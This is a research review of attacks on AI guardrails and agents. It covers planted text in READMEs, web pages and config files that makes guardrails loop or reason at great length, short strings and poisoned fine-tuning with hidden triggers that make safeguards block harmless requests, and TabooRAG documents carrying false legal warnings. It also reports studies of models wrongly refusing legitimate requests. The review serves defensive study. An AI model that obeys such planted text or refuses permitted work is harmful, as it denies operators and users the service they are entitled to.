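A text that merely resembles an analysis has a limited effect. Zhou and colleagues started their search with rough texts that produced analyses of about 2,195 characters, close to the harmless baseline. A stripped-down text that imitated only one part of an analysis produced 5,084 characters, or 2.6 times the baseline, while the full version from the same search produced 33,895. An ordinary security document that discusses risks is therefore unlikely to stall a guardrail, and an attacker has to search for a text that does.

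### Signs inside the model

Zhou and colleagues also measured what happens inside a guardrail during one of these long analyses, and found two differences from normal operation.

One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The model computes a score s(i, j) for how relevant each earlier token j is to the token it is writing at position i, and turns the scores into weights:

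a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

For each token it processes, a model gives the earlier tokens positive attention weights that add up to 1. It computes many sets of these weights in parallel, and researchers often average them. Zhou and colleagues measured the average weight that tokens in the guardrail's analysis gave to section headings, including headings the guardrail had written itself. This weight was 9.6 times higher when the guardrail was caught in a loop than in normal operation. They describe a cycle in which the guardrail writes a heading, draws on it to write more text in the same pattern, and then draws on that text too.

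The other difference concerns entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of the model's next-token prediction is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. Zhou and colleagues found an average of 0.264 bits per token in normal analyses and 0.132 bits in loops. If the model were always choosing between two tokens, these averages would mean giving the likelier one a probability of about 95.5% and 98.2%, respectively. Both averages are low because much of any text is predictable, such as the second half of a long word. Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the guardrail has stopped reasoning and is filling in a template.

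These measurements don't show what causes a loop. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so low entropy could simply result from the repetition. Loops that arise without an attacker look similar. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to make reasoning models loop, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. When a loop began, entropy fell sharply towards zero. Attention was concentrated on the most recent tokens and a few fixed ones, so once the recent text had become repetitive, it encouraged more repetition. The models also began repeating ideas before they repeated exact wording.

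One small open model looped on 62% of the problems, while Claude Opus 4.1 with its reasoning mode on looped on about 5%. Because models already fail this way, an attacker only needs to steer a guardrail into a loop.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an output can become too long. In overthinking, the model stays on its task and would eventually stop, but it writes far more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the output no longer moves towards an ending, usually because the model is repeating itself. Zhou and colleagues' attack starts as overthinking, since the extra analysis is still about safety, and sometimes turns into drift.

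Not every slowdown attack produces low entropy. The most recent one, by Miao and colleagues, raises the model's uncertainty so that it keeps doubting and revisiting its answer. It made responses up to 31.5 times as long on a set of school mathematics problems. But attention behaved much as it does in Zhou and colleagues' account. The later reasoning continued to give weight to a doubtful phrase that the model had written at the start, and this weight was higher in successful attacks than in failed ones. Duan and colleagues saw a surge of hesitant, high-entropy words just before many loops, followed by the collapse in entropy. This suggests that uncertainty can prolong an analysis, while near-certainty keeps a loop going.

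### Searching on a surrogate

The attacker can read the whole of a surrogate's analysis, unlike the target's. Zhou and colleagues therefore search for the text p* that makes the surrogate's analyses longest on average:

p* = arg maxₚ E_c [ |φ(c, p)| ]

Here |φ(c, p)| is the length of the analysis that the surrogate writes when the context c contains the planted text p, and E_c is the average over many contexts. The "arg max" is the p that gives the largest average.

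The search averages the length of the analysis across contexts because the attacker does not know the user's task. For example, a text that produces 60,000 characters of analysis in one context and 1,000 in each of nine others would average 6,900. A text that produces 20,000 in each of the ten would average 20,000, so the search would keep the second text.

A text that works on the surrogate could still fail on other models. Attacks that tune a string of tokens to one model's parameters often fail this way, because other models have different parameters. According to Gu and colleagues, Engorgio prompts prepared on one model made the outputs of its close relatives only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Zhou and colleagues' texts, by contrast, are fluent English, and their effect depends on their meaning and layout. Even guardrails from different companies do the same job, their instructions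 call for similar analyses, and their developers have trained them to follow structured instructions closely.

The results with other prompt templates support this explanation. On three models, texts prepared with the ToolSafe template produced analyses 13% to 18% shorter when used with the template of TaskShield, another guardrail system. With the template of a third system, MELON, the analyses were the same length or up to 5% longer. The explanation does not predict how strongly a text will affect a particular model, so an attacker has to test the text on that model or use it without knowing its effect.

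### Results on eight guardrail models

In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues used TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail model from the ToolSafe project, as the surrogate. They tried the texts on it and seven other models, with agent contexts from three benchmarks. AgentDojo contains tasks that require tools, some with injection attacks. ASB covers a range of safety scenarios, including privacy and financial harm. AgentHarm contains explicitly harmful requests.

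They also ran the search in two ways. One used a language model to propose new texts, and the other, which took less compute, changed texts by fixed rules. This gave six results for each model and 48 in all. They marked a result as a loop if the analysis repeated itself more than ten times.

| Guardrail model | Lowest amplification | Highest amplification | Longest analysis (characters) | Loops, out of 6 |
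|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B (the surrogate) | 39.9 | 50.2 | 47,736 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.0 | 26.3 | 521,697 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.5 | 63.4 | 80,803 | 3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 38,644 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 56,117 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.5 | 27.7 | 61,981 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 24.4 | 19,987 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 | 23.9 | 28,872 | 0 |

The consistency of the 48 results is the strongest evidence that the attack exploits something guardrails share rather than a quirk of the surrogate. DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher peaks than the surrogate, even though it was not used to prepare the texts. Most models had similar ratios on all three benchmarks, so the kind of task mattered little.

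Zhou and colleagues note that the analyses in the 20 looping results would have continued indefinitely without a length limit, so their ratios partly reflect where the limit was. The other 28 results show that the attack doesn't depend on loops. GLM-4.7, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash never looped, and their analyses still grew at least 15-fold.

The tests measured the length of the analysis, not the delay, so they do not show how long a user would have waited. The AgentHarm results also matter less for denial of service, because a slow check on a request to write malware does not hurt legitimate users unless they are waiting for the same guardrail.

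The newer models in the table, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini 3 Flash, came out around the end of 2025 or early in 2026, and even these are not among the strongest models available in December 2026. Liu and colleagues got very long reasoning from commercial models newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, but they sent their prompts directly to the models and did not test them as guardrails.

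### A planted README in OpenHands

OpenHands has no separate guardrail to stall, because the agent's own model rates the risk of each action. Zhou and colleagues found that imitating a safety analysis suits this design less well, since the model's main job is to finish the coding task. They instead used text that made the risk hard to rate, so the model reasoned for longer about each action.

In one experiment, OpenHands used DeepSeek-V3.2 to work on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source projects, and attack text was planted in three places. Without an attack, the model used about 84 reasoning tokens per action.

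| Where the text was | Average amplification (reasoning tokens) | Highest | Tasks with more than threefold amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| README file | 25.9 | 36.3 | 3 of 3 |
| Configuration file | 11.9 | 20.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Comment in the code | 5.5 | 13.2 | 1 of 3 |

The README probably had the strongest effect because the agent reads it early, so the text is in the history for nearly every later action. The agent sees a code comment only if it opens that part of the program.

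It is unclear how many tasks the experiment used. Zhou and colleagues report 20, but the last column counts tasks out of three, and a third of 20 is not a whole number. The averages also fit a sample of three. For code comments, an average of 5.5 over three tasks gives a total of 16.5. Subtracting the highest value, 13.2, leaves 3.3 for the other two, which is consistent with only one task being above 3. If the averages do come from three tasks, 25.9 is a rough figure.

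Zhou and colleagues estimate nearly an hour of checking per task by multiplying 138 seconds, the normal time for 15 checks of 9.2 seconds each, by 25.9.

This calculation multiplies a time by a ratio of token counts, which is only right if the model spends all 9.2 seconds writing reasoning tokens. It probably doesn't. Writing 84 tokens in 9.2 seconds would be about nine tokens a second, which is slow for a hosted model, so some of the time presumably goes on reading the history and writing the command itself. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for such cases. If an attack multiplies one part of a process by A, and that part normally takes a fraction f of the total time, the whole process takes

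1 + f × (A − 1)

times as long. With A = 25.9 and f = 1, the 138 seconds become the hour that Zhou and colleagues estimate. If writing the reasoning takes half of the normal time, the result is about 31 minutes, and if it takes a fifth, about 14 minutes. Nobody has published the true fraction for OpenHands. Even 14 minutes would be a serious delay for a developer waiting for a small repair.

The increases in tokens and delay can be much closer when the guardrail is separate and does little besides write its analysis. One of Zhou and colleagues' attacks made ShieldAgent, the desktop guardrail that checks every action three times, produce 18.4 times as many tokens and take 14.4 times as long. In a system where several agents passed messages through a shared guardrail, tokens grew 7.2-fold on average and delay 8.0-fold.

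Kumar and colleagues provide some independent support for the OpenHands result. They tested the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode on 90 artificial examples with puzzles planted in README files, code and skill files, which hold instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs. Reasoning grew by up to 17 times. Unrelated puzzles can work here because the agent itself reads them, and its job is to carry out tasks. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why puzzles fail against a separate guardrail.

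### Why a planted file continues to act

When an agent reads a README, the text stays in its history during that session. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with planted text that, once read, makes the agent reason at greater length in its later steps too. The agents' reasoning became up to ten times as long, while they completed their tasks nearly as accurately as before.

The attack persists across sessions because the text stays in the README, not because the model's parameters have changed. A new session starts with an empty history, but the agent opens the same file again, often as one of its first steps. Restarting the agent therefore doesn't help for long, and switching to another model may not help either if the text also works on that one.

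Removing the text ends the effect for anyone who has the corrected version, whereas a model that someone has corrupted during training needs retraining or replacement. But copies of a software project made before the correction keep the text until their owners update them. Someone also has to find the text first. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an attacker can produce a new variant for coding agents for about $0.46, or $0.07 with the cheaper form of the attacker's search, so different projects could contain differently worded versions, and looking for one would miss the rest.

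## Does a guardrail that reasons better become easier to stall?

Zhou and colleagues say it does. They considered replacing a guardrail with a more capable model as a defence, and concluded that this would backfire because "models with stronger reasoning produce longer loops". Their argument has four steps:

1. A guardrail is useful partly because it follows the operator's instructions about how to analyse an action.
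2. More capable models follow such instructions more faithfully.
3. A guardrail can't reliably tell the operator's instructions from planted text that looks like them.
4. Therefore a more capable guardrail works through the planted text more faithfully, and takes longer.

Step 3 is the doubtful one, because a more capable model might also be better at noticing that part of its checklist came from a README. Zhou and colleagues expected stronger models to notice this and say their results showed the opposite, but they report no experiment that varies only the strength of the guardrail. Their eight models came from different developers, who trained them differently. Without an attacker, stronger models seem to loop less. Duan and colleagues' problems trapped Claude Opus 4.1 in loops far less often than they trapped a small open model.

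The word "stronger" also covers three properties that don't always go together: how well the model judges difficult cases (capability), how much it normally writes before a verdict, and how readily it follows structure planted in its input (obedience). The four steps are about obedience and depend on it rising with capability.

### One text, three models

Zhou and colleagues' test of WebGuard, the guardrail for browser agents, comes closest to a direct comparison. WebGuard reads a text version of the current page, judges one proposed click or entry at a time and keeps no memory between checks. The researchers hid text in the pages of a small test shop, where the agent had to search for products, fill a cart and check out. With GPT-4o mini as the guardrail, average guardrail tokens per task rose from 793 to 31,203. The researchers then gave the same text to two other models.

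| Guardrail model | Token amplification | Delay amplification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.3 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.7 | 2.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o mini is not, so if reasoning ability made a guardrail easier to stall, R1 should have had the larger ratio. Zhou and colleagues conclude that guardrails are vulnerable mainly because they follow instructions, not because they reason deeply. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about stronger models, unless GPT-4o mini follows instructions more readily than R1 despite being less capable.

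A small amplification ratio can still add many tokens if the model normally writes a lot. GPT-4o mini's amplification of 39.3 adds 38.3 times its normal output, and R1's amplification of 4.5 adds about 3.5 times. If R1 normally writes more than about 11 times as much as GPT-4o mini, the text added more tokens to R1's output. For Qwen3.5-9B, the threshold is about 23 times. Zhou and colleagues don't give the normal output of R1 or Qwen in this test, but in their main tests Qwen normally wrote about 30 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

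The ranking of the models also depends on the set-up. In the main tests, which used a different prompt template and different planted texts, Qwen and GPT-4o mini were about equally vulnerable: their analyses grew 23-fold and 21-fold. With WebGuard, Qwen's analyses grew only 2.7-fold, even though Zhou and colleagues had prepared the planted text for that test on Qwen itself. The same model can therefore look fragile or robust depending on the guardrail's instructions and how closely the planted text matches them.

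### What the operator pays for

The operator pays for the whole analysis and the agent waits for it, so the normal length of a guardrail's output matters as much as the ratio. Gu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report this baseline along with the ratio when the baseline is very small.

For the main tests, each baseline is the attacked length divided by its ratio. These figures are for AgentDojo contexts, with texts that a language model proposed.

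| Guardrail model | Normal analysis (characters, approx.) | Under attack (characters) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 700 | 14,103 | 20.6 |
| TS-Guard-8B | 1,000 | 42,959 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,300 | 28,872 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,400 | 80,803 | 59.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,400 | 36,066 | 25.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1,600 | 38,644 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2,200 | 61,981 | 27.7 |
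| Qwen3.5-9B | 20,900 | 482,344 | 23.1 |

Six of the eight ratios lie between 20 and 28, although the normal lengths differ by a factor of 30. How much those six models wrote under attack depended mostly on how much they usually wrote. Qwen wrote by far the most, but it is one of the two smallest models in the table whose size is public, so its long analyses don't reflect unusual capability.

The table doesn't show exactly how output length under attack relates to normal length. Four of the models, including Qwen, were looping, so their totals depend partly on where the length limit stopped them. But the table does suggest that a model an operator picks for its long, careful analyses will also cost more to run under attack.

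### Changing the reasoning of one model

A cleaner test varies the reasoning setting on a single model. Kumar and colleagues did this with o1, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. They planted a puzzle in the material o1 read before answering factual questions.

| Reasoning effort | Normal reasoning tokens | With the planted puzzle | Amplification |
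|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3 |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7 |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6 |

The amplification ratio shows no trend with reasoning effort, but the total number of tokens used under attack roughly doubles from low to high effort. Someone who compared only the ratios would pick high effort over low, even though it uses more tokens.

Normal reasoning rose by only 8% from medium to high effort, but reasoning under attack rose by 39%. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that the effort setting barely changed how much two reasoning models wrote on arithmetic and made only modest differences on logic problems. The setting seems to act mainly as an upper limit, which easy questions rarely reach. An attack pushes the model towards that limit, so raising it could add little reasoning on ordinary work but a lot under attack. Operators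 who test a higher setting only on harmless traffic would then underestimate how much it exposes them to these attacks.

These results come from a model answering questions, and similar unrelated puzzles barely slowed a guardrail in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The effort setting also changes how long a model thinks rather than how capable it is.

Kumar and colleagues also compared successive models and concluded that newer ones are more vulnerable. Under attack, o3-mini from January 2025 wrote 2,180 reasoning tokens per question and GPT-5 from August 2025 wrote about 3,600. At the prices they quote, the cost of an attacked question rose from about 1 cent to 3.6 cents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,710 tokens and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900.

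Their other results make this trend less convincing. On the same questions, o1, which is older than both OpenAI models in the comparison, wrote 7,150 tokens under attack, twice as many as GPT-5. On a second set of questions, o3-mini wrote 4,900 tokens and GPT-5 wrote 2,940. The developer's training choices seem to matter at least as much as the release date. A puzzle planted in README files multiplied the amount of reasoning by 1.4 in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, by 3.9 in Codex running GPT-5.4 and by 12.1 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6.

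### Does obedience grow with capability?

Studies of prompt injection measure how often a model follows instructions planted in its input, which is close to the obedience in Zhou and colleagues' argument. Some of these studies support step 2. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) gave models a passage to process that contained a planted instruction to abandon part of their task. In the Qwen3 family, the 1.7-billion-parameter model complied 26% of the time, the 4-billion model 74% and the 32-billion model 95%. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models, and the strongest was the easiest to attack on every benchmark in the comparison.

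But size alone doesn't explain these differences. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) found that planted text succeeded 47.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 and 42.5% against the 14-billion version, which the researchers had compressed to fit on one graphics card. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was about as good at the ordinary task followed the planted text only 27.1% of the time. Even the largest model in *Self-Study Reconsidered* often ignored planted demands for a particular output format, and an attack on a guardrail depends on the model adopting planted structure.

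Training can also make a model less obedient without making it smaller or weaker. In *Meta-SecAlign*, fine-tuning against prompt injection made attacks succeed less often on all three Llama models, so a capable model doesn't have to follow whatever structure it reads. Zhou and colleagues suggest similar training for guardrails but haven't tested it.

Turning on reasoning may make a model more likely to follow planted text. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that interpret physical scenes, ran Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases with three reasoning settings. Average output rose from 76 tokens with reasoning off to 1,958 on medium and 2,080 on high. Planted text succeeded 54.6% of the time with reasoning off, 66.8% on medium and 66.5% on high. Going from medium to high didn't raise the success rate, but the two settings produced nearly the same amount of text, so the test can't show whether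 much longer reasoning would raise it further.

### A guardrail trained to be brief

ShieldAgent, the guardrail that checks each desktop action three times, shows how much a guardrail's training matters. It is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned to write a short analysis and then a one-word verdict, and a check normally produces about 170 tokens. TS-Guard-8B, which is about the same size but writes a structured analysis, produced 40 to 50 times its normal output when it read planted text.

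Zhou and colleagues report that ShieldAgent resisted planted text because it had been trained to stop early. They got a large increase in output only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, and they filled the extra output with a planted checklist based on ShieldAgent's risk categories. Two of the three checks then reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and the other produced 1,092. The total for one action rose from 504 tokens to 9,284, and the time from 12.4 seconds to nearly three minutes. At that rate, checking a task of 8 to 12 actions would take 24 to 36 minutes.

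The attacker that Zhou and colleagues describe can plant text in files and pages, but can't modify the guardrail service or change how its operator runs it. That attacker couldn't have forced the model to keep writing past the point where it would have stopped, because doing so requires control over the software that generates its output. Someone with that control could more easily switch the guardrail off. The 18.4-fold increase therefore measures what happens when the stopping mechanism fails, perhaps because an operator has configured it badly, and shouldn't be counted with the results of planted text alone. Zhou and colleagues don't give a separate figure for how much the planted text lengthened ShieldAgent's output without forcing, so it is unclear how well ShieldAgent resisted the attack.

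If shorter reasoning protects a guardrail, it may do so with little loss of accuracy. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guardrails on analyses of different lengths, and those trained on a single sentence, about 15 tokens on average, performed about as well as those trained on full analyses. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested how well several commercial models judged whether prompts were attacks. Every one did better with its reasoning mode off, on a score that combined how many attacks a model caught with how many of its alarms were correct. Na also found that reasoning did not improve a moderation model's accuracy. All three studies concern text classification, though, and judging an agent's action in a long history may need more reasoning.

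The single-sentence guardrails also suggest an experiment missing from the debate. A researcher could train one base model on short analyses and again on long ones, confirm that both versions are equally accurate, and give them the same attack text. If only the long version stalled, the cause would be its habit of writing long analyses rather than its reasoning ability. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) describes another way to control reasoning length, called budget forcing, in which software cuts the reasoning off at a set number of tokens or prompts the model to continue if it stops too soon. This can test whether longer reasoning changes the verdict, but it can't measure how far an attack can lengthen the reasoning, because the software sets the length.

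For reasoning-extension attacks, the evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Zhou and colleagues'. A guardrail that normally writes more, or has a higher output limit, can use more compute under attack. A more capable guardrail may also use more if its developers made it write longer outputs or follow instructions more closely, but no published test shows that capability itself is the cause.

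### Wrongful blocking

Refusal-inducing attacks don't need the guardrail to write anything long, so we can learn little about them from the evidence about length. Zhang and colleagues tested short strings that make a safeguard reject harmless requests, and found that newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. Across seven set-ups, the attack succeeded on average 75.5% of the time against the first version, 89.5% against the second and 93.2% against the third. The gap was widest when the string could appear anywhere in the request and had to avoid a list of toxic words, with success rates of 39.3% against the first version and 81.8% against the third. All three versions give a label with little or no written reasoning, so this trend doesn't show whether reasoning makes a guardrail easier or harder to trigger.

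GPT-4o was much harder to trigger than Llama Guard 3 or GPT-3.5. When attackers could query a model but not read its parameters, strings added to the end of a request succeeded 85.1% of the time against Llama Guard 3, 52.7% against GPT-3.5 and 15.5% against GPT-4o. Strings prepared on Llama Guard 3 and reused on GPT-4o succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models resist these attacks because meaningless text affects step-by-step thinking less. This is a guess, and GPT-4o is a poor example because it does not normally reason at length before answering. A simpler explanation is that a more capable model is better at ignoring gibberish.

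A more capable model may resist crude attacks but still fall for planted text that makes sense. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems that look up documents before answering a question. Its attack, TabooRAG, plants a document that makes the topic look legally or ethically off limits. On one set of questions, it made the small model Llama-3-8B refuse 61.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 refuse 76.3% of the time. An older attack, which planted a crude command to discuss something dangerous, caused refusals 74.8% of the time in Llama-3-8B but only 5.6% in GPT-5.2.

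The trend across Li and colleagues' nine models is uneven. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 64.4% of the time, while the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 81.2%. The documents were prepared on DeepSeek-V3.2, which may have raised its rate. GPT-5.2 both wrote the documents and judged which answers counted as refusals, so its high rate may partly reflect its own standard for what sounds forbidden. However, it also refused 83.3% of the time when the documents had been tuned to make Llama-3-8B refuse. All nine models were answering questions rather than acting as guardrails.

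Comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off give mixed results for harmless and borderline requests. *PowerBench* (2026) gave eight recent models 768 requests, most of them about shifting power between groups. Compared with no reasoning, the odds of a refusal were 0.31 times as high at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.21 times as high at the next one up. A model that refused half the requests without reasoning would refuse about 24% at the lowest setting and 17% at the next. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found almost no effect in four pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, where the refusal rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), telling models to think step by step had only small, inconsistent effects on how often they refused harmless requests that sounded harmful.

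*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) is more relevant to guardrails because it used the models as safety classifiers. Reasoning made them more accurate overall, but when the operator allowed only a few false positives, it could reduce the share of dangerous content they caught. In one example, the model's confidence that a safe input was unsafe started low and rose as it reasoned. To avoid blocking inputs like this, the operator has to set a higher threshold for blocking, which lets some dangerous content through. An attacker might exploit the same tendency by planting a document that gives the guardrail a plausible reason to treat safe content as unsafe, although *Reasoning's Razor* did not test attacks.

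More capable models are better at resisting refusal-inducing attacks that use strings of odd words or crude commands. They have not reliably resisted believable false warnings, and the studies that switched reasoning on and off did not test such warnings.

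## How can harmless content be made to look unsafe?

Refusal-inducing attacks exploit the same weakness that makes safeguards reject harmless requests even without an attack. Researchers have attacked two kinds of safeguard, separate guardrail models and the main model's own safety training.

### Why safeguards reject harmless requests

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. But harmful requests have harmless parts too. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video also contains ordinary wording for asking for help and a mention of video production. The example doesn't mark the fakery as the reason for refusing, so the model can come to associate refusal with the harmless parts as well. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls harmless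 cues that end up causing refusals "refusal triggers".

In one test, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. The researchers kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. They also paraphrased the rewrites more and more loosely, until some of the original details were gone.

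They then fine-tuned small open models to reduce a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

The loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired response, which is a refusal for a harmful request and an answer for a harmless one. When α is 1, the model learns only from refusals. When α is 0.2, each harmless example counts four times as much as each harmful one. This is how often a version of Llama 3 refused the harmless rewrites:

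| | Before fine-tuning | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewrites | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Loosest paraphrases | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The last column is unsurprising because a model trained only to refuse will refuse almost anything. The middle column is better evidence because that model was also trained to answer harmless requests, yet it refused most of the rewrites, and it refused fewer as they grew less like the harmful originals. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern inside a Llama 2 model, where the harmless questions it refused had internal representations closer to those of the refusal triggers than the questions it answered did.

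The associations can spread to unrelated harmless requests. After fine-tuning on data that included about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from none. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with 248 built from the refusal triggers, it refused about 1%, although it also complied with harmful requests somewhat more often. The researchers fine-tuned these small models themselves, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial models, whose developers use far more data and test for this problem.

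Commercial models also refuse some harmless requests. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026, *Defensive Refusal Bias*) collected 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams sent to three models from 2024 while defending computer systems in a college competition. The models refused or gave only vague help on 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. The words may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may also have differed in what they asked for.

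Sensitive words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals poorly on their own. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only these features scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, as we would expect from Xue and colleagues' account.

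The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself made the models more likely to refuse. Requests with both sensitive words and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

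### Short strings that trip a safeguard

Zhang and colleagues looked for a short piece of text that would make a safeguard reject any harmless request it was attached to. Their search starts with an openly harmful request, which the safeguard blocks whatever else is in the input. It then replaces and deletes pieces of that text, keeping changes that make it shorter and less obviously harmful while the safeguard still blocks. Each candidate text p gets a score, and lower is better:

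score(p) = average over harmless requests m of E(m, p) + w₁ × length(p)² + w₂ × S(p)

E(m, p) measures how far the safeguard is from blocking m when p is attached, and S(p) is the similarity between p and the harmful request the search began with. The coefficients w₁ and w₂ weight length and similarity. The search produced strings of about 179 characters when it ignored concealment, compared with an average of about 40 when it took concealment into account.

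The finished strings make little sense to a person, but they still contain fragments that the safeguard associates with harm. Xue and colleagues found something similar when they removed the harm from training requests and the remainder still caused refusals. However, Zhang and colleagues were not studying that mechanism, and some of their strings keep unpleasant words.

The table gives the share of harmless requests that the target rejected at each of the attacker's four levels of access.

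| Attacker's access | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the template, read the parameters | 97.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Edit the template, send queries | 85.1% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Add bad training examples | not tested | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Add a hidden trigger in training, edit the template | not tested | 77.8% | 12.5% |

The 97.4% figure is for strings that averaged 30 characters, used only English words and sat at the end of the request. Access to the parameters helps because Llama Guard answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". An attacker who can read the parameters can calculate how each change to the string affects the probability of "unsafe", even when the verdict stays the same. An attacker who can only send queries has to try changes at random. Zhang and colleagues found that this search mostly deleted words, leaving strings of about 12 characters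 that were less effective.

Banning toxic words is a weak defense. When the search had to avoid a list of them, the strings grew to about 49 characters but still caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.6% of requests. The label can also be unrelated to the request. In one example, Llama Guard 3 classified a logic puzzle about assigning seven employees to departments as child exploitation when the string was attached.

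The two attacks on training used very little data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service with 10 bad examples, or 20 for the version with a hidden trigger. The trigger is an ordinary polite sentence, so a person reading the template would see nothing odd. This version worked on GPT-3.5 but had much less effect on GPT-4o. These attacks work only if someone fine-tunes a model on data the attacker supplied, so they threaten companies that customise models more than people who use a standard one.

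GPT-4o was more robust against every attack Zhang and colleagues tried on it, but a rate of 12% to 15% could still matter for an agent, because the chance of at least one wrongful block grows with the length of the task. In these tests, though, GPT-4o was answering requests, not checking an agent's actions.

### Can an attacker reach the template?

The strongest results assume that the attacker can change the user's prompt template. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption with a case study of AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models. It keeps its templates in local files and on a settings page. A public database listed 46 security flaws in the program, most involving unauthorised access to files. When the researchers put one of their strings into the template of a test application that solved mathematics problems, Llama Guard 3 blocked almost all requests.

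The listed flaws could sometimes have let attackers reach the files, but because developers fix known flaws, the list doesn't show how often this would be possible in practice. Posing as a supplier of templates may be easier, since people copy recommended templates from articles and forums, but the victim would have to overlook some gibberish in the template.

The attack is also easy to notice once it works. A user whose every request fails will soon look for the cause, and deleting the string solves the problem. A hidden trigger that fires only on certain requests would be harder to diagnose, because all other requests would still succeed.

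An attacker needs much less access to plant the string in a file that an agent adds to the model's input. Zhang and colleagues mention this attack but did not test it, and their other results suggest that it would work less well. The attacker would not control where the string ended up in the input. Strings inserted at a random point blocked 83.5% of requests on Llama Guard 3 when the attacker could read the model's parameters, and 51.3% when the attacker could only send queries. The strings also worked best on short requests. The longest requests tested had about 3,000 characters, and an agent's history can be many times longer.

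Whether an attack works also depends on the guardrail's instructions. Llama Guard's standard prompt instructs it to judge only the last user message, so it may not judge a string in a README if the agent's software labels the README as something else. A guardrail for agents can't ignore such material as easily, because it has to consider what the agent has read to detect prompt injections.

### False warnings in retrieved documents

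TabooRAG, the attack by Li and colleagues on systems that look up documents before answering, needs a collection that outsiders can add to, such as a wiki or a forum. It uses one planted document per question. To succeed, the document d has to meet two conditions for the question q:

d ∈ R(q) and G(q, R(q)) is a refusal

R(q) is the set of documents that the search returns, five in most of the tests, and G is the model that writes the answer. The document must therefore be similar enough to the question for the search to find it, and must make the subject look restricted. If the question is about who somebody is, the document might describe an invented court order protecting that person's identity. When the model reads this false claim, it refuses because of its safety training, even though the document contains no instruction to refuse.

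In TabooRAG, the attacker prepares the document on a surrogate system and never queries the target. An earlier method, Jamming Attack, improved its text by repeatedly querying the target, which took an average of 3,913 model calls per question, compared with nine for TabooRAG.

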